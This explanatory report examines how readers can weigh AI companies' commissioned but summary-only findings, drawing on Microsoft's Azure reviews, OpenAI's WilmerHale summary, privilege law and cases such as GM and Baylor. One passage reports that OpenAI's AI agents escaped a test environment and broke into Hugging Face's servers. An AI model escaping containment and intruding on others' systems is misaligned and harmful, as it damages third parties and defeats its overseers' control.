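# How to weigh findings that AI companies commission and publish only in summary

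## What a summary-only finding is

AI companies commission outside law firms, auditors and testing organisations to examine their conduct and their models, and the public often sees only a summary of the result. A commissioned finding is a conclusion from work that the examined company arranged, whether or not it paid for it. The assessor is the outside firm that does the work. Summary-only disclosure means that the company publishes the conclusion but withholds the report, the evidence and the methods, so readers have to decide how much to believe from a few paragraphs.

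Microsoft made a disclosure of this kind in May 2025. Employees and members of the public had raised concerns about press reports that the Israeli military was using Azure, the company's cloud computing service, and its AI products to target civilians in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded that it had conducted an internal review and hired an outside firm for more fact-finding. After interviewing dozens of employees and reviewing documents, it said, it had "found no evidence to date" that anyone had used these technologies to target or harm people in the conflict. Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) noted for the Associated Press that the post was unsigned. Gizmodo pointed out that Microsoft also did not name the outside firm, and Microsoft published no report. Readers therefore had little evidence of what Microsoft had asked the firm to examine, or whether the firm would have worded the result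 the same way.

### Investigations, audits and evaluations

An investigation uses documents, messages and interviews to establish what happened in particular events and who did it. Law firms do much of this work. According to the summary OpenAI released, the firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents when it examined the board's brief removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

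An audit establishes whether a claim is true or whether a practice meets a standard, so it needs criteria before it can begin. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest attempt to define an audit for AI. It is a long proposal whose many contributors include staff of organisations that assess AI companies for a living. It describes an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's records, technologies and claims by a qualified party, and sorts audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system over a limited period. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. According to the proposal, as of January 2026 the top two levels were not yet feasible and only a few pieces of work had reached the first. AI audits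 from that period could therefore detect honest mistakes more easily than deliberate deception.

An evaluation establishes what a model can do or tends to do. Testers give the model tasks, or try to break through its safeguards, and record the results. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly to include measurements of the organisation, but most outside testing so far has focused on the model.

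None of these can replace the others. An evaluation may show that a model refuses to help with a cyberattack without establishing whether managers overruled the safety team before release. An investigation may clear the managers but not test the model. Treating one as a substitute for another can lead to what Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error, in which the assessor is right about the component it examined but readers draw the wrong conclusion about the company.

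Developers also hire outsiders for reasons that have little to do with checking. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, lists three functions for outside assessment. Assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, for instance by rerunning them, probe the same safety claims with their own methods, or add expertise and staff when the developer is short of either. The Forum acknowledges that the third function is less about evaluating safety claims. A company could therefore report truthfully that outside experts took part in its testing even if nobody outside had checked its conclusions.

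Readers can't rely on everyday usage to tell these jobs apart. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, wrote that METR's task was to investigate the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, called the same task an independent audit. "Investigation" is the better word because the question was what the agents had done and how.

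### A scale of disclosure

Whatever the kind of work, the company and the assessor can publish more or less of it. Five levels cover most cases.

| Level | What the public receives | What a reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare statement | Word that a review is under way or has ended | A commitment to hold the company to |
| 2. Company's conclusions | The result in the company's words | A claim that later facts can contradict |
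| 3. Assessor's summary | A short text that the assessor wrote or approved | The assessor's name behind the wording |
| 4. Redacted report | The report with passages removed, plus a redaction statement | Most of the reasoning, and the assessor's word on the cuts |
| 5. Full report | Everything the assessor delivered | Methods, evidence and conclusions, as far as the assessor recorded them |

A redaction statement is the assessor's public note on whether the company removed material and whether the removals affected the conclusions.

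The bottom of the scale is an announcement with no findings, such as the one in November 2026 by the board of the chipmaker NVIDIA that independent lawyers were helping it with an investigation. OpenAI disclosed slightly more in October 2026, when it fired three safety researchers and announced that an investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It did not specify which policies or what information. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Nothing in OpenAI's account points to an outside assessor, so this was not a commissioned finding in the full sense, but it was disclosed in the same way, and the public has no means of choosing between OpenAI's account and Korbak's.

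Microsoft's statement of May 2025 is at the second level. So is a document it later published about a second review. That document runs to several pages and names the law firm, but Microsoft wrote it, and nothing in it indicates that the law firm approved the wording. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is at a much higher level because METR released a detailed report.

A company that discloses little is not necessarily hiding a problem. Brundage and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny than exists today, but they accept that some details should stay confidential, including those that would help an attacker defeat a model's safeguards. They would let auditors and companies publish summarised or redacted versions of a report while boards, executives and in some cases regulators read all of it. An outside reader may be unable to tell whether a summary was written to protect confidential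 details or to hide a problem.

### Where information drops out

Information can go missing at six steps between the facts and the published text: the choice of assessor, the scope, the access, the assessor's judgement, the redaction and the summary.

The first loss can come before any work starts, when a company picks its own assessor. It can choose a sympathetic one, or one that lacks the skill to find the problem, and the public never learns what a different firm would have concluded. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), experts have raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

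Scope means the questions, dates, systems and people that the assessor is to examine. Microsoft was unusually open about this in its May 2025 statement. It said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, or see the Israeli defence ministry's government cloud operations, which run through other providers. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. Those are large exclusions for a review of how a military used software. Scope also includes timing, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they think most useful.

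Access is a separate matter and covers the documents, staff, models and data that the assessor can reach. A broad question is of little use if the answer is in files the assessor never sees. Brundage and colleagues found that at the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had the same access to a model as any ordinary user, and only a few had deeper access.

Once assessors have the evidence, they still have to judge whether a lapse counts as a breach, or whether a test score is alarming or merely high. The lack of technical standards leaves much of this judgment to the individual firm and, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, makes the results of different assessors hard to compare. The firm may also want the company to work with it again. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money, and that outsiders can rarely tell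 from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding.

Redaction removes what the company regards as secret. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the intellectual property a lab most wants to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and that this leads to arguments. Some companies have wanted more control than redaction gives them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning the company could not change, delay or block them. OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, while the labs and evaluators were still in talks, two people familiar with the discussions told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over publication.

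Last, someone shortens the result to a page or a sentence, and qualifications and methods are the obvious things to cut. Brundage and colleagues found such omissions in system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Some cards mention outside evaluators only in general terms, and companies sometimes do not name the evaluators at all.

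Later steps cannot restore what earlier steps left out, so a review with a narrow scope will produce a narrow report, however much of it the company publishes. The scale of disclosure therefore measures only the last two steps, redaction and summary. A weak review published in full could reach the fifth level, above a thorough review summarized in two sentences at the second.

### Null findings and clean results

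A null finding, such as "We found no evidence of a problem," reports the outcome of a search. It is a clean result only if the review also gives good grounds for believing there was no problem. For that, the search must have been likely to find a problem if there was one. Whether it was depends on the review's scope, access and method, which a summary-only disclosure usually leaves out.

It is easy to go from saying that a company found no evidence to saying that no evidence exists. Microsoft wrote that it had found no evidence of harm. Gizmodo paraphrased this as Microsoft saying there is no evidence, though its reporter immediately added that this went only as far as Microsoft could examine. Microsoft went partway in the same direction when it ended its statement by saying that, based on everything it then knew, it believed it had abided by its human rights commitments in Israel and Gaza.

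On August 6, 2025, *The Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure to store phone calls recorded through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Nine days later Microsoft announced a second review, this time by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical help from a consulting firm. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* reports that Covington found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's reporting, including information on the Israeli defense ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. In September Microsoft told the ministry that it was disabling certain subscriptions and services.

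The first finding may well have accurately described what the first reviewers found, but it was a poor guide to what a better-targeted search would find four months later. Microsoft has not explained the difference in either document. One likely reason is that the second team had something definite to test, since Microsoft described the newspaper's allegations as "additional and precise". Covington worked from Microsoft's own business data, not from a newly opened source outside the company. Neither Covington, Microsoft nor the consultants looked at the ministry's content at any point.

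That restriction limits the second finding too. Business records can show how much storage a customer used, where, and which services it ran, but they are a weak guide to what the stored files contained. So Microsoft's summary supports parts of *The Guardian*'s account without settling whether the recordings were there. A reader should not treat it as full confirmation, or treat the May statement as clearing Microsoft.

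Null findings also go out of date. AI systems change constantly, and Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can be accurate on the day of the assessment but misleading within weeks. Microsoft's "to date" was a fair qualification, but it is easy to miss.

### Who can look behind a summary

Prosecutors and regulators can start from a company's summary and demand the records behind it, provided those records exist. On December 3, 2026, the US attorney general, Todd Blanche, issued a memo telling federal prosecutors to assess whether a company's files allow a reliable account of how people there used AI, what warnings they had, and what the system did. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the memo creates no new legal duties and requires no particular form of record-keeping. It does single out arrangements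 under which an AI provider stores neither the prompts nor the outputs. An official deciding whether to open a case can accept a vague summary if the underlying records survive.

Researchers cannot compel companies to disclose anything, but they can test publicly available models and compare what companies and evaluators have published. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, and identified 179 findings of significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they could find no public record of the company making a specific and proportionate fix and attributing it to the finding. This is also a null finding, and Casper and his co-authors treat it as one, because companies may have fixed some of the problems without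 saying so. The count does show that outsiders usually cannot confirm whether they did.

Everyone else has only the published summary. Customers choose whether to build on a model, investors whether to buy shares, employees whether to stay, and voters whether to ask for stricter laws. Most of them will never be able to question the assessor, and many have to decide before a fuller account appears, if one ever does.

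## How a law firm's investigation becomes a public summary

When a company hires lawyers to investigate it, American law gives them good reasons to write little down and publish even less. The main reason is legal privilege, which lets a company withhold its communications with its lawyers and the lawyers' working papers. Privilege affects the investigation from the day the company hires counsel.

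Three cases from outside AI show how an investigation becomes a public summary, because courts, Congress or critics later tested what the public had been told. In 2014 General Motors published a 325-page report on why it had taken 11 years to deal with a deadly ignition switch. In 2016 Baylor University in Texas published 13 pages of findings on its handling of sexual assault reports. In 2021 the NFL, the American football league, published no report on harassment at its Washington team. It had told the investigating lawyer to deliver her findings orally.

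### From the engagement letter to the public text

An investigation usually begins when a board, or a special committee of directors who had no part in the events, hires a law firm. An engagement letter then sets out what the firm will examine and deliver. GM's question was narrow. Anton Valukas, the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, told a Senate subcommittee that the company had asked him to determine why the recall had taken so long (Valukas, 2014, *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*).

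Baylor gave its law firm a broader mandate. The university's governing board, the regents, hired Pepper Hamilton in August 2015 for "an independent and external review" of how the university responded to complaints under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. The engagement letter did not mention litigation. Five months into the work, Baylor and the firm added a statement that everything the firm prepared was privileged and in anticipation of litigation. The firm's tasks stayed the same, but the new wording later helped Baylor withhold documents from women who sued it. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas recounted this history in *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (2020).

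Next the lawyers collect documents, before they do most of the interviews. Leslie Gomez, one of the Pepper Hamilton partners in charge, testified that her team gathered terabytes of email archives and phone records and built chronologies from them before questioning each witness. The team kept revising its plan as it learned more.

Each interview should open with an Upjohn warning. The lawyer tells the employee that the lawyer represents only the company, that their conversation is privileged, and that the privilege belongs to the company. The company can therefore later share what the employee said with others, including prosecutors. The warning is fair to witnesses, but it gives anyone with something to hide a reason to be careful. A short public summary is unlikely to show how guarded the witnesses were.

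The firm then reports to its client. Gomez described a presentation of about ten hours, given to some of Baylor's regents on May 2, 2016, that included draft findings, draft recommendations and a chronology linked to documents. A second presentation followed on May 11 and 12. The court could not tell from the record how the two differed, or whether regents who saw the first had asked for changes.

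Last, the client decides what to publish. Baylor released its thirteen pages, which Pepper Hamilton helped prepare, under the regents' name. It also released a separate ten-page list of 105 recommendations on the firm's letterhead. On the scale of disclosure, the thirteen pages fall between a company's own conclusions and an assessor's summary.

### What privilege covers

Two protections apply to a law firm's investigation. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material that lawyers or their client prepare because they expect litigation.

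The leading case on both is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's lawyers sent a questionnaire to managers abroad and interviewed 86 people. After the company voluntarily disclosed some of the payments, the Internal Revenue Service demanded the questionnaires and interview notes. A lower court had limited the privilege to employees senior enough to direct the company's response to legal advice. The Supreme Court rejected that limit, reasoning that junior and middle-ranking employees often have the information lawyers need.

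The Court also distinguished communications from facts. An employee cannot refuse to tell the government what he knows just because he has also told the company's lawyer, but the government cannot demand his conversation with the lawyer. Upjohn had given the tax agency a list of the employees involved, and agents had already interviewed about 25 of them. The distinction works tolerably for an agency or a litigant that can question witnesses. The public cannot, so in practice it learns neither the facts nor what the employee told the lawyer.

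Notes of witness interviews get more protection than ordinary work product, which an opponent can sometimes obtain by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent. Because interview notes also reveal what the lawyer thought worth recording, the Court required a far stronger showing to obtain them.

Companies investigate themselves for several reasons at once, and it was once unclear whether they could still claim attorney-client privilege when legal advice was only one of those reasons. Harry Barko, a former employee of the defence contractor KBR, alleged that it had inflated costs and accepted kickbacks in wartime Iraq, and he asked for the files of its internal investigation. A trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over because it had investigated to comply with regulations and its own code of conduct. The D.C. Circuit overturned that order in *In re Kellogg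 Brown & Root, Inc.* (2014). The judges held that legal advice need only be "one of the significant purposes" of an investigation, even when a regulation requires the company to investigate. They conceded that the privilege can keep critical evidence from the court.

Under the ruling, a law requiring AI developers to investigate serious incidents would not by itself make the resulting files public. The D.C. Circuit also confirmed that the privilege can cover non-lawyers working as the lawyers' agents. A technical consultant who examines an AI system for a law firm could therefore be covered, while an evaluator working directly for the developer on a routine model test would have a much weaker claim to the privilege.

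### How disclosure gives the protection away

A company waives, or gives up, attorney-client privilege when it reveals a significant part of a protected communication to outsiders. The waiver can extend to everything else on the same subject. Work-product protection is harder to lose, since it generally survives disclosure unless an adversary gets the material or becomes much more likely to get it.

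Regulators are often adversaries in this sense, as the law firm Morgan Lewis learned in *SEC v. Herrera*. Its client General Cable, a wire manufacturer, had found accounting errors in Brazil, and the firm interviewed dozens of employees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, opened its own investigation. In October 2013 the lawyers gave SEC staff oral accounts of 12 of the interviews. Companies often share findings this way in the hope of lenient treatment. The SEC later sued two executives of the company's Latin American business, who asked for the interview notes.

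Morgan Lewis argued that it had never given the SEC the notes themselves. In its *Order on Defendants' Motion to Compel Production from Non-Party Law Firm* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found little or no difference between handing over notes and reading out their substance. The court ordered the firm to produce its notes of the 12 interviews it had read out in this way. Notes of the other interviews stayed protected even though the firm had shared them with General Cable's auditor, because the auditor was not an adversary. A 28-page slide presentation for the SEC did not waive protection either, because it named the witnesses but left out what they had said.

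The parties ended the dispute by agreement, which JD Supra took as a sign that nobody would appeal. The magistrate judge's order does not bind other courts, but it clearly warns lawyers that disclosing details orally instead of in writing will not protect them.

Publishing little detail helps protect an investigation's files from disclosure. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to give shareholders of the power company FirstEnergy the files of two investigations into a bribery scandal. Heller, Ongun and Laroche (2025), in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, note that FirstEnergy had shared only "bare conclusions" with its auditor and others. In response to the ruling, the law firm O'Melveny advised companies to use "controlled summaries" and limited distribution.

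In *Doe 1 et al v. Baylor University* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2017), Judge Robert Pitman held that Baylor had waived attorney-client privilege for the whole investigation by publishing much more than bare conclusions. Word&Way's *Baylor Ordered to Turn Over Documents in Sex Assault Lawsuit* (2017) quotes him asking whether the university could fairly protect the rest when it had "intentionally, publicly, and selectively released certain details". He contrasted Baylor's text with an email from an earlier case, in which a company had written that "our attorney has confirmed that we are not infringing". That sentence had not waived privilege, but a commissioned finding stated that way would tell readers almost nothing beyond its conclusion.

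Pitman left Pepper Hamilton's work product protected because Baylor had not yet used the investigation as a defence, and he warned that doing so could change the result. By 2020 Baylor had done so, and Magistrate Judge Andrew Austin ordered the university to produce the work product as well. In 2025, a court comparing the two rulings explained that by the second, Baylor had repeatedly cited the investigation as evidence that it was not indifferent to assaults, as reported by McGuireWoods (2025).

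A company does not always lose privilege just by mentioning an investigation in court. KBR mentioned its investigation in a motion, and Faegre Baker Daniels' *Appeals Court Decision Protects Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigation* describes how the D.C. Circuit let it keep its protection in 2015. GM's interview notes also stayed protected after it gave government agencies a report that cited many of the interviews. According to the Florida order, the New York judge in GM's case saw no sign that the company had used the report offensively or presented it selectively.

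### Why counsel advises saying little

These rulings make it risky to publish a full report even when the findings are good, and much safer to publish only the conclusion. A report that clears the chief executive will usually still contain names, dates, missed warnings and criticism of somebody, all of which a plaintiff can use. Publishing it may also open the files behind it to plaintiffs. GM was allowed to withhold its notes but Baylor had to hand over its files, so a lawyer advising a board cannot be sure how the next judge will rule.

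Cautious lawyers tend to give the same advice whatever an investigation found. OpenAI's board released only a summary of the WilmerHale review, and Microsoft summarised Covington's work in its own words. Many lawyers would recommend publishing only a summary whether or not the client had done anything wrong. The lack of a published report is therefore weaker evidence of bad findings than it may seem, but a company can also hide bad findings this way without doing anything unusual.

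An oral report is more cautious still, because it leaves no finished document to leak, quote or subpoena. In the women's lawsuit against Baylor, Gomez testified that Pepper Hamilton had never written a narrative report beyond the published findings. The firm's emails and billing records mentioned a "draft report", but Gomez said they referred to presentation notes and an internal document. Baylor also argued that the women's lawyers could ask regents what facts they knew, but not which facts Pepper Hamilton had presented to them. The women replied that this blocked even basic questions, because the regents had relied heavily on the firm for their facts.

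Some reasons for withholding a report have little to do with privilege. Witnesses may have spoken on the understanding that nobody would publish their accounts. Baptist Standard's *Written Pepper Hamilton report could have delayed action, Baylor regents say* quotes a regent who said the board had promised to protect victims: "We wanted to protect their identities, their stories." The regents also said that a written report could have delayed action. An employee whom a report accuses of ignoring a complaint may sue for defamation. Lawsuits over the underlying events may also be pending or imminent. The lawsuit that led to Pitman's and Austin's rulings began about a month after Baylor published its findings.

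Most of these arguments support redacting a report, and few justify having no report at all. At a meeting of the Baylor Faculty Senate (2016), a member pointed out that Pepper Hamilton had also reviewed Occidental College, which received a long executive report. The senator said such reports had become public with some redactions to protect victims and staff.

### What outsiders could check, and what came out later

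GM's report contained the most material for critics. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that it described lawyers who failed to heed warnings about punitive damages and a safety team that tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. GM dismissed 15 employees. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas cleared the chief executive, Mary Barra, and the general counsel, Michael Millikin, and found no evidence of a deliberate cover-up.

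Twelve days after publication, the Center for Auto Safety (2014), an advocacy group, sent Valukas a detailed attack on his report. It accused him of leaving out documents in which senior managers had treated stalling as a safety defect, and called the report a corporate defence against criminal charges. In a separate statement, the group said he had interviewed more than 230 people, but none about the 2001 decision to use the dangerous switch. It also said he had ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to the government.

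The Center had a stake in the dispute, and its accusations do not prove that Valukas reached the wrong conclusions. But anyone could compare them with the report, and members of Congress could question him and Barra at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing. In September 2015, federal prosecutors charged GM with concealing the defect from its regulator, and the company agreed to forfeit $900 million in return for a deferred prosecution. Readers who had accepted "no deliberate cover-up" as final would have had little reason to expect that charge.

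In *Findings of Fact*, its public summary of the investigation, the Baylor University Board of Regents admitted a "fundamental failure" to implement Title IX but described no events that a reader could check. In *Regents should release the full Pepper Hamilton report*, the Baylor Line Foundation, an alumni body, called the summary a list of the regents' conclusions rather than a summary of specific facts.

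Regents gave the press specifics five months later. Daniels (2016), in *Baylor Provides Details from Alleged Sexual Assaults Involving Football Players*, relayed that the investigation had linked 19 players to alleged sexual or domestic assaults since 2011. Most people could still learn only what the regents chose to reveal of Pepper Hamilton's findings, and only when they chose to reveal it. The lawsuits uncovered more, but slowly. Some of the emails and billing records that mentioned a draft report emerged only in mid-2019, and the order to produce the firm's work product came four years after the summary. A summary can therefore be honest about how serious a problem is and still leave readers unable to tell who did what.

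The Washington case left outsiders with almost nothing to check. The team hired the lawyer Beth Wilkinson in July 2020, and the NFL later took over her investigation. When it ended a year later, the league fined the team $10 million. A letter from the Office of Rep. Beyer records that the league refused to release detailed findings, citing the "sensitivity of the allegations". Outsiders could tell from the fine that the NFL took the findings seriously, but not what the findings were.

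The House Oversight Committee (2022) released the original engagement letter, which called for a written report, and said that the league's commissioner, Roger Goodell, had personally told Wilkinson to present her findings orally. It also found an agreement between the league and the team to pursue a "joint legal strategy". The Associated Press (2022) reported that the two sides had signed it days after the league announced that it was taking over. Under the agreement, neither could share information from the investigation without the other's consent. The team's owner, Daniel Snyder, who was himself accused of misconduct, may therefore have been able to block the release of the findings.

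In December 2022 the committee published a 79-page report. According to Sports Illustrated's *Committee Finds NFL 'Buried' Beth Wilkinson Investigation Into Commanders* (2022), it concluded that Snyder had "permitted and participated in" troubling conduct and that the league had buried Wilkinson's findings. *U.S. House report Dan Snyder had role in toxic Commanders culture* recorded the team's reply that the report did not advance public knowledge of its workplace "in any way". Congressional investigators have political motives of their own, and their report cannot fully replace the one Wilkinson never wrote. The engagement letter and the agreement are firmer evidence because they show how the written report was dropped, whether or not readers trust the committee's view of Snyder.

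### Whether a board's counsel can be independent

Companies often call these investigations independent, but lawyers disagree about whether the word fits. The women suing Baylor argued that if Pepper Hamilton was an independent investigator, it was not acting as Baylor's lawyer, so its files were not privileged. Baylor answered in a filing that there was no "rigid dichotomy" between the two roles (quoted in Presnell on Privileges, *Baylor Univ. in Major Privilege Battle Over Law Firm's Investigation Documents*, 2017). Judge Pitman agreed with Baylor, though he acknowledged that a Pennsylvania court had ruled the other way in a case about Penn State University that he found hard to distinguish.

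The best argument for an investigator's independence is that their reputation matters more to them than any one client. Gomez testified in 2019 that she and her partner had worked hard to be known for openness and for saying what they thought. "We are not litigators," she said, describing their work as policy, auditing and compliance. Austin observed that this undercut Baylor's claim that the firm had been preparing for litigation, but neither side had asked him to reopen that question. A special committee can strengthen the argument for independence by keeping the executives under investigation from supervising the lawyers.

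However, a lawyer owes loyalty to the client, which here is the organisation whose conduct is in question. GM's choice of Valukas shows how close the ties can be. His firm was already GM's outside counsel, and Barra and the board retained him together. The ABA Journal's *GM hires Valukas of Jenner & Block for internal recall probe* reported at the outset that he would work with Millikin, the general counsel he later cleared. Valukas may have been right about both executives, and his investigation did reach Barra's office. But a reader has to take his judgement of them partly on trust, because one had helped hire him and the other was working with him.

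Part of the disagreement comes from using "independent" to mean both free to reach conclusions and free to publish them. A law firm may have the first freedom without the second. Pepper Hamilton's findings left Baylor's regents "shocked", in one regent's word, but the regents still decided how much to tell the public.

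## Company reviews compared with what emerged later

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Finding out whether it did requires fuller evidence, which usually comes late, through a lawsuit, a leak or a reporter. Five cases from technology companies allow some comparison of summaries with later evidence, though in the fifth the only such evidence is the other side's account.

### The WilmerHale summary, phrase by phrase

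On November 17, 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, hundreds of employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board reinstated him. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, then left the board, while the fourth director, Adam D'Angelo, stayed.

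The journalist Ronan Farrow, who investigated the episode for *The New Yorker* with Andrew Marantz, says the departing directors had demanded an outside investigation as a condition of leaving. He said this in an April 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. A special committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired WilmerHale on December 8, and OpenAI published the committee's summary in March 2024.

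OpenAI described the mandate as a review of "the events concerning" Altman's removal, which could cover one weekend or several years. WilmerHale did look beyond the weekend, because it also evaluated management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board and others it identified itself. Those issues presumably included whether Altman had misled his directors, which was the question most readers had. OpenAI published no result for any of them.

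The counts of more than 30,000 documents and "dozens of interviews" are evidence of effort, but a reader can't tell from them whether the lawyers had the directors' private messages, or how many of the documents were relevant to Altman's honesty. OpenAI also wrote that "many" employees and current and former directors cooperated, but didn't say who had declined.

The conclusions come from two different bodies, and it is easy to run them together.

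| Wording in the summary | Whose conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| There was "a breakdown in trust" | WilmerHale's, as the committee reported it | Whether Altman had given the directors reason to distrust him |
| The board's public post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" | WilmerHale's | Whether the main rationale, his lack of candour, was true |
| The decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" | WilmerHale's | Whether the directors distrusted what he told them about safety |
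| The board acted "without a full inquiry" | WilmerHale's | What a full inquiry would have found |
| His conduct "did not mandate removal" | WilmerHale's | What the conduct was, and whether it justified removal |
| Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, are "the right leaders for OpenAI" | The board's | Whether WilmerHale agreed |

The second row is the most favourable to the old board, and few people noticed it. Outside lawyers had concluded that the directors gave their real reasons when they accused Altman of a lack of candour, although the accusation could still have been mistaken.

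The phrase "did not mandate removal" got much more attention. It means that removal was not required, and the same sentence in the summary says the board acted "within its broad discretion". Together, the two findings mean that the directors were free to fire Altman or keep him. That could be true whether he had done little wrong or had behaved in a way that would have led a careful board to dismiss him. The committee never published the standard WilmerHale used to decide what would mandate removal. It could have been company law, Altman's employment terms or the lawyers' own idea of good governance. Some readers reasoned that WilmerHale must have found no lies, because lying to a board would surely mandate removal, but that follows only if the firm's standard required removal for lying.

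Press coverage on the day of publication claimed more than the text did. In *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, Gerut (2024) reported for Fortune that the review had found the board should not have fired Altman, and that it ended speculation that he had been "up to something nefarious". WilmerHale's published findings support neither claim. Gerut did see that OpenAI had not explained what caused the loss of trust, which was the main gap.

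Taylor and Summers later overstated the safety finding. When Toner and McCauley criticised OpenAI in *The Economist* in May 2024, Taylor and Summers replied that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. Their reply merged two findings, one about the directors' motives and one about whether Altman's conduct required his removal, into a claim broader than either.

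The endorsement of Altman came from the board alone. OpenAI introduced it with the words "Based on the record developed by WilmerHale", which lends it some of the firm's authority, but the summary contains no recommendation from WilmerHale that Altman stay. The "full Board" that accepted the committee's recommendation had only three members before OpenAI added new directors that day. Taylor and Summers had supervised the review, and D'Angelo had voted for the firing under review.

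### What former directors and the trial added

Toner gave her own account on a podcast two months after the summary. According to Fortune (2024), she said Altman always had an innocuous-sounding explanation, and that after years of this the four directors "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". In October 2023 she had co-published a paper that was more favourable to the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival developer, than to OpenAI's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board. WilmerHale interviewed members of the old board, so it could have checked this allegation by comparing their recollections. The summary includes no finding on it.

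Much more became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Brockman for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* that a magistrate judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the dismissal. When the case reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026, several of the people involved testified under oath.

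Sutskever confirmed that he had written a report on Altman's leadership at the request of other directors. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating "an environment not conducive to" the safe development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most mental work (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). The directors relied partly on this report when they voted. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* that Toner testified there was "no one single cause" but a pattern concerning Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley listed "buckets of concerns" in a video deposition, including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, and that she had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied the dishonesty.

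Testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, bears directly on the finding about product safety. She was asked in a deposition whether Altman had told the truth when he said the legal team had decided that a new model did not need to go before the company's deployment safety board. She answered "No," according to *Close and Friendly*, a post on ppb1701's personal blog. A blog is a weak source for sworn testimony, but the exchange is consistent with other accounts. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended in court that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it needed none. Farrow and Marantz also found people who alleged that Altman had deceived directors and executives about safety testing requirements.

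This evidence makes the summary's wording look narrow. "Product safety" may be accurate if it means the directors did not think a particular model was about to hurt anyone. But a director who doubts what the chief executive says about safety reviews is concerned about both trust and safety. McCauley testified that the board worried about its oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A reader of the summary would reasonably have concluded that safety played no part in the firing, which the testimony doesn't support.

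The evidence also suggests how WilmerHale could find a real loss of trust but no conduct that required dismissal. Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that he and Farrow had found no "smoking gun", only an accumulation of small incidents. A lawyer who tests each incident separately against a high standard might find none serious enough, but directors who had to rely on Altman's word each week were entitled to weigh them together.

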